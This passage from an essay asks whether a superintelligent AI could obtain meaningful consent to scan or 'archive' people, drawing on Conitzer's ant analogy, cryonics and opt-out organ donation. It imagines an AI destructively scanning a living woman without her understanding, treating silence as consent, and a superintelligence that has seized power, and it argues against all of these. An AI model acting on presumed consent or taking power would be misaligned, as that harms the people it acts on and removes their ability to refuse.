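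Conitzer also imagines a human council that tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer isn't sure the council's question means anything, because the ants would have to be very different to understand the options. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what was good for them.

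If an AI were that far beyond us, words such as "scan" and "store" might describe what it did with people no better than an ant's concepts describe an antifungal. It might ask the teacher whether it could archive her because "archive" was the closest word she had. She might then agree to something she had never considered, or refuse something the AI had never planned to do. Asking what she would accept on reflection wouldn't help if nobody who understood the option could be much like her.

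People may be able to consent to something without understanding it. Dougherty thinks they can consent to a surprise without knowing even roughly what it will be. For example, a woman can tell her husband to surprise her on her birthday. But she knows what sort of thing he is likely to plan, and he knows she isn't consenting to something like surgery. No such shared understanding would limit an AI whose options she couldn't imagine. Telling it to do whatever it thought best would be more like giving a doctor general consent to any treatment, which bioethicists usually discourage.

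Refusing is easier than consenting, because the teacher doesn't need to understand the AI's options to forbid it to do anything to her body or mind that it can't explain to her. She might miss out on something as useful as the antifungal, but adults are entitled to turn down benefits.

The comparison to ants is also a poor justification for destructive scanning. People understand what it means for someone to take their brain apart, even if they couldn't understand why an AI wanted to. A surgeon who can't explain immunology to a patient can still tell her that he wants to remove her leg, and she can still refuse. Conitzer considers the possibility that a superintelligence would be only somewhat ahead of us, so that people could still contribute to decisions with a lot of effort and help. But he doubts that humans can understand everything important, and notes that physicists still lack a good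 intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

### People who choose brain preservation

Some people already ask for something close to archiving when they sign up for cryonics. They typically have time to think about it, nobody is threatening them, and they don't give up any of their natural lives. They may not know how likely it is to work, but they can know that it is a gamble. We could hardly expect much better consent to something so uncertain.

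Some advocates now recommend brain preservation as a response to AI risk. They worry that people who expect to die of old age have a reason to want superintelligence soon, even if it is dangerous, because it might cure ageing. Bostrom published a simple model of this gamble in February 2026. Suppose someone has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence would give them about 1,400 if it went well. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, building it now increases their life expectancy when

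(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as p is below about 97%. Bostrom hasn't said that anyone should act on this result. The advocates' answer is that dying people would have less reason to gamble if they could have their brains preserved and wait until AI was safe.

These people's choices suggest that storage isn't always bad for someone. A company that scans them after death, as they asked, doesn't wrong them. But their choices are weak evidence of what everyone else would want, and they don't give permission on anyone else's behalf, just as a woman who donates a kidney doesn't give the surgeon permission to take one from her brother.

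The consent people give when they sign up for cryonics wouldn't cover most AI archiving, even of themselves. A woman who signs a cryonics contract at 35 lets a particular company preserve her after she dies, but she hasn't agreed to let an AI take her brain apart at 36, while she is still alive. If she signed up because she wanted people to build superintelligence more slowly, she might especially object to being archived by a superintelligence that had seized power.

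People who haven't signed up for brain preservation haven't necessarily refused it. Some have never heard of it or can't afford it, while others want an ordinary death. An AI could treat their silence as agreement and scan everyone at death unless they had objected, much as some countries do with organ donation. Supporters of opt-out donation say it respects people's wishes if opting out is easy, but critics call this presumed consent a fiction. Organ donation is also easier to justify because it can save other people's lives and does the dead donor little harm, whereas a scan could expose the donor, or someone with her memories, to a very long and possibly terrible life. It would be much better for the AI to ask people while they were alive and could safely say no.
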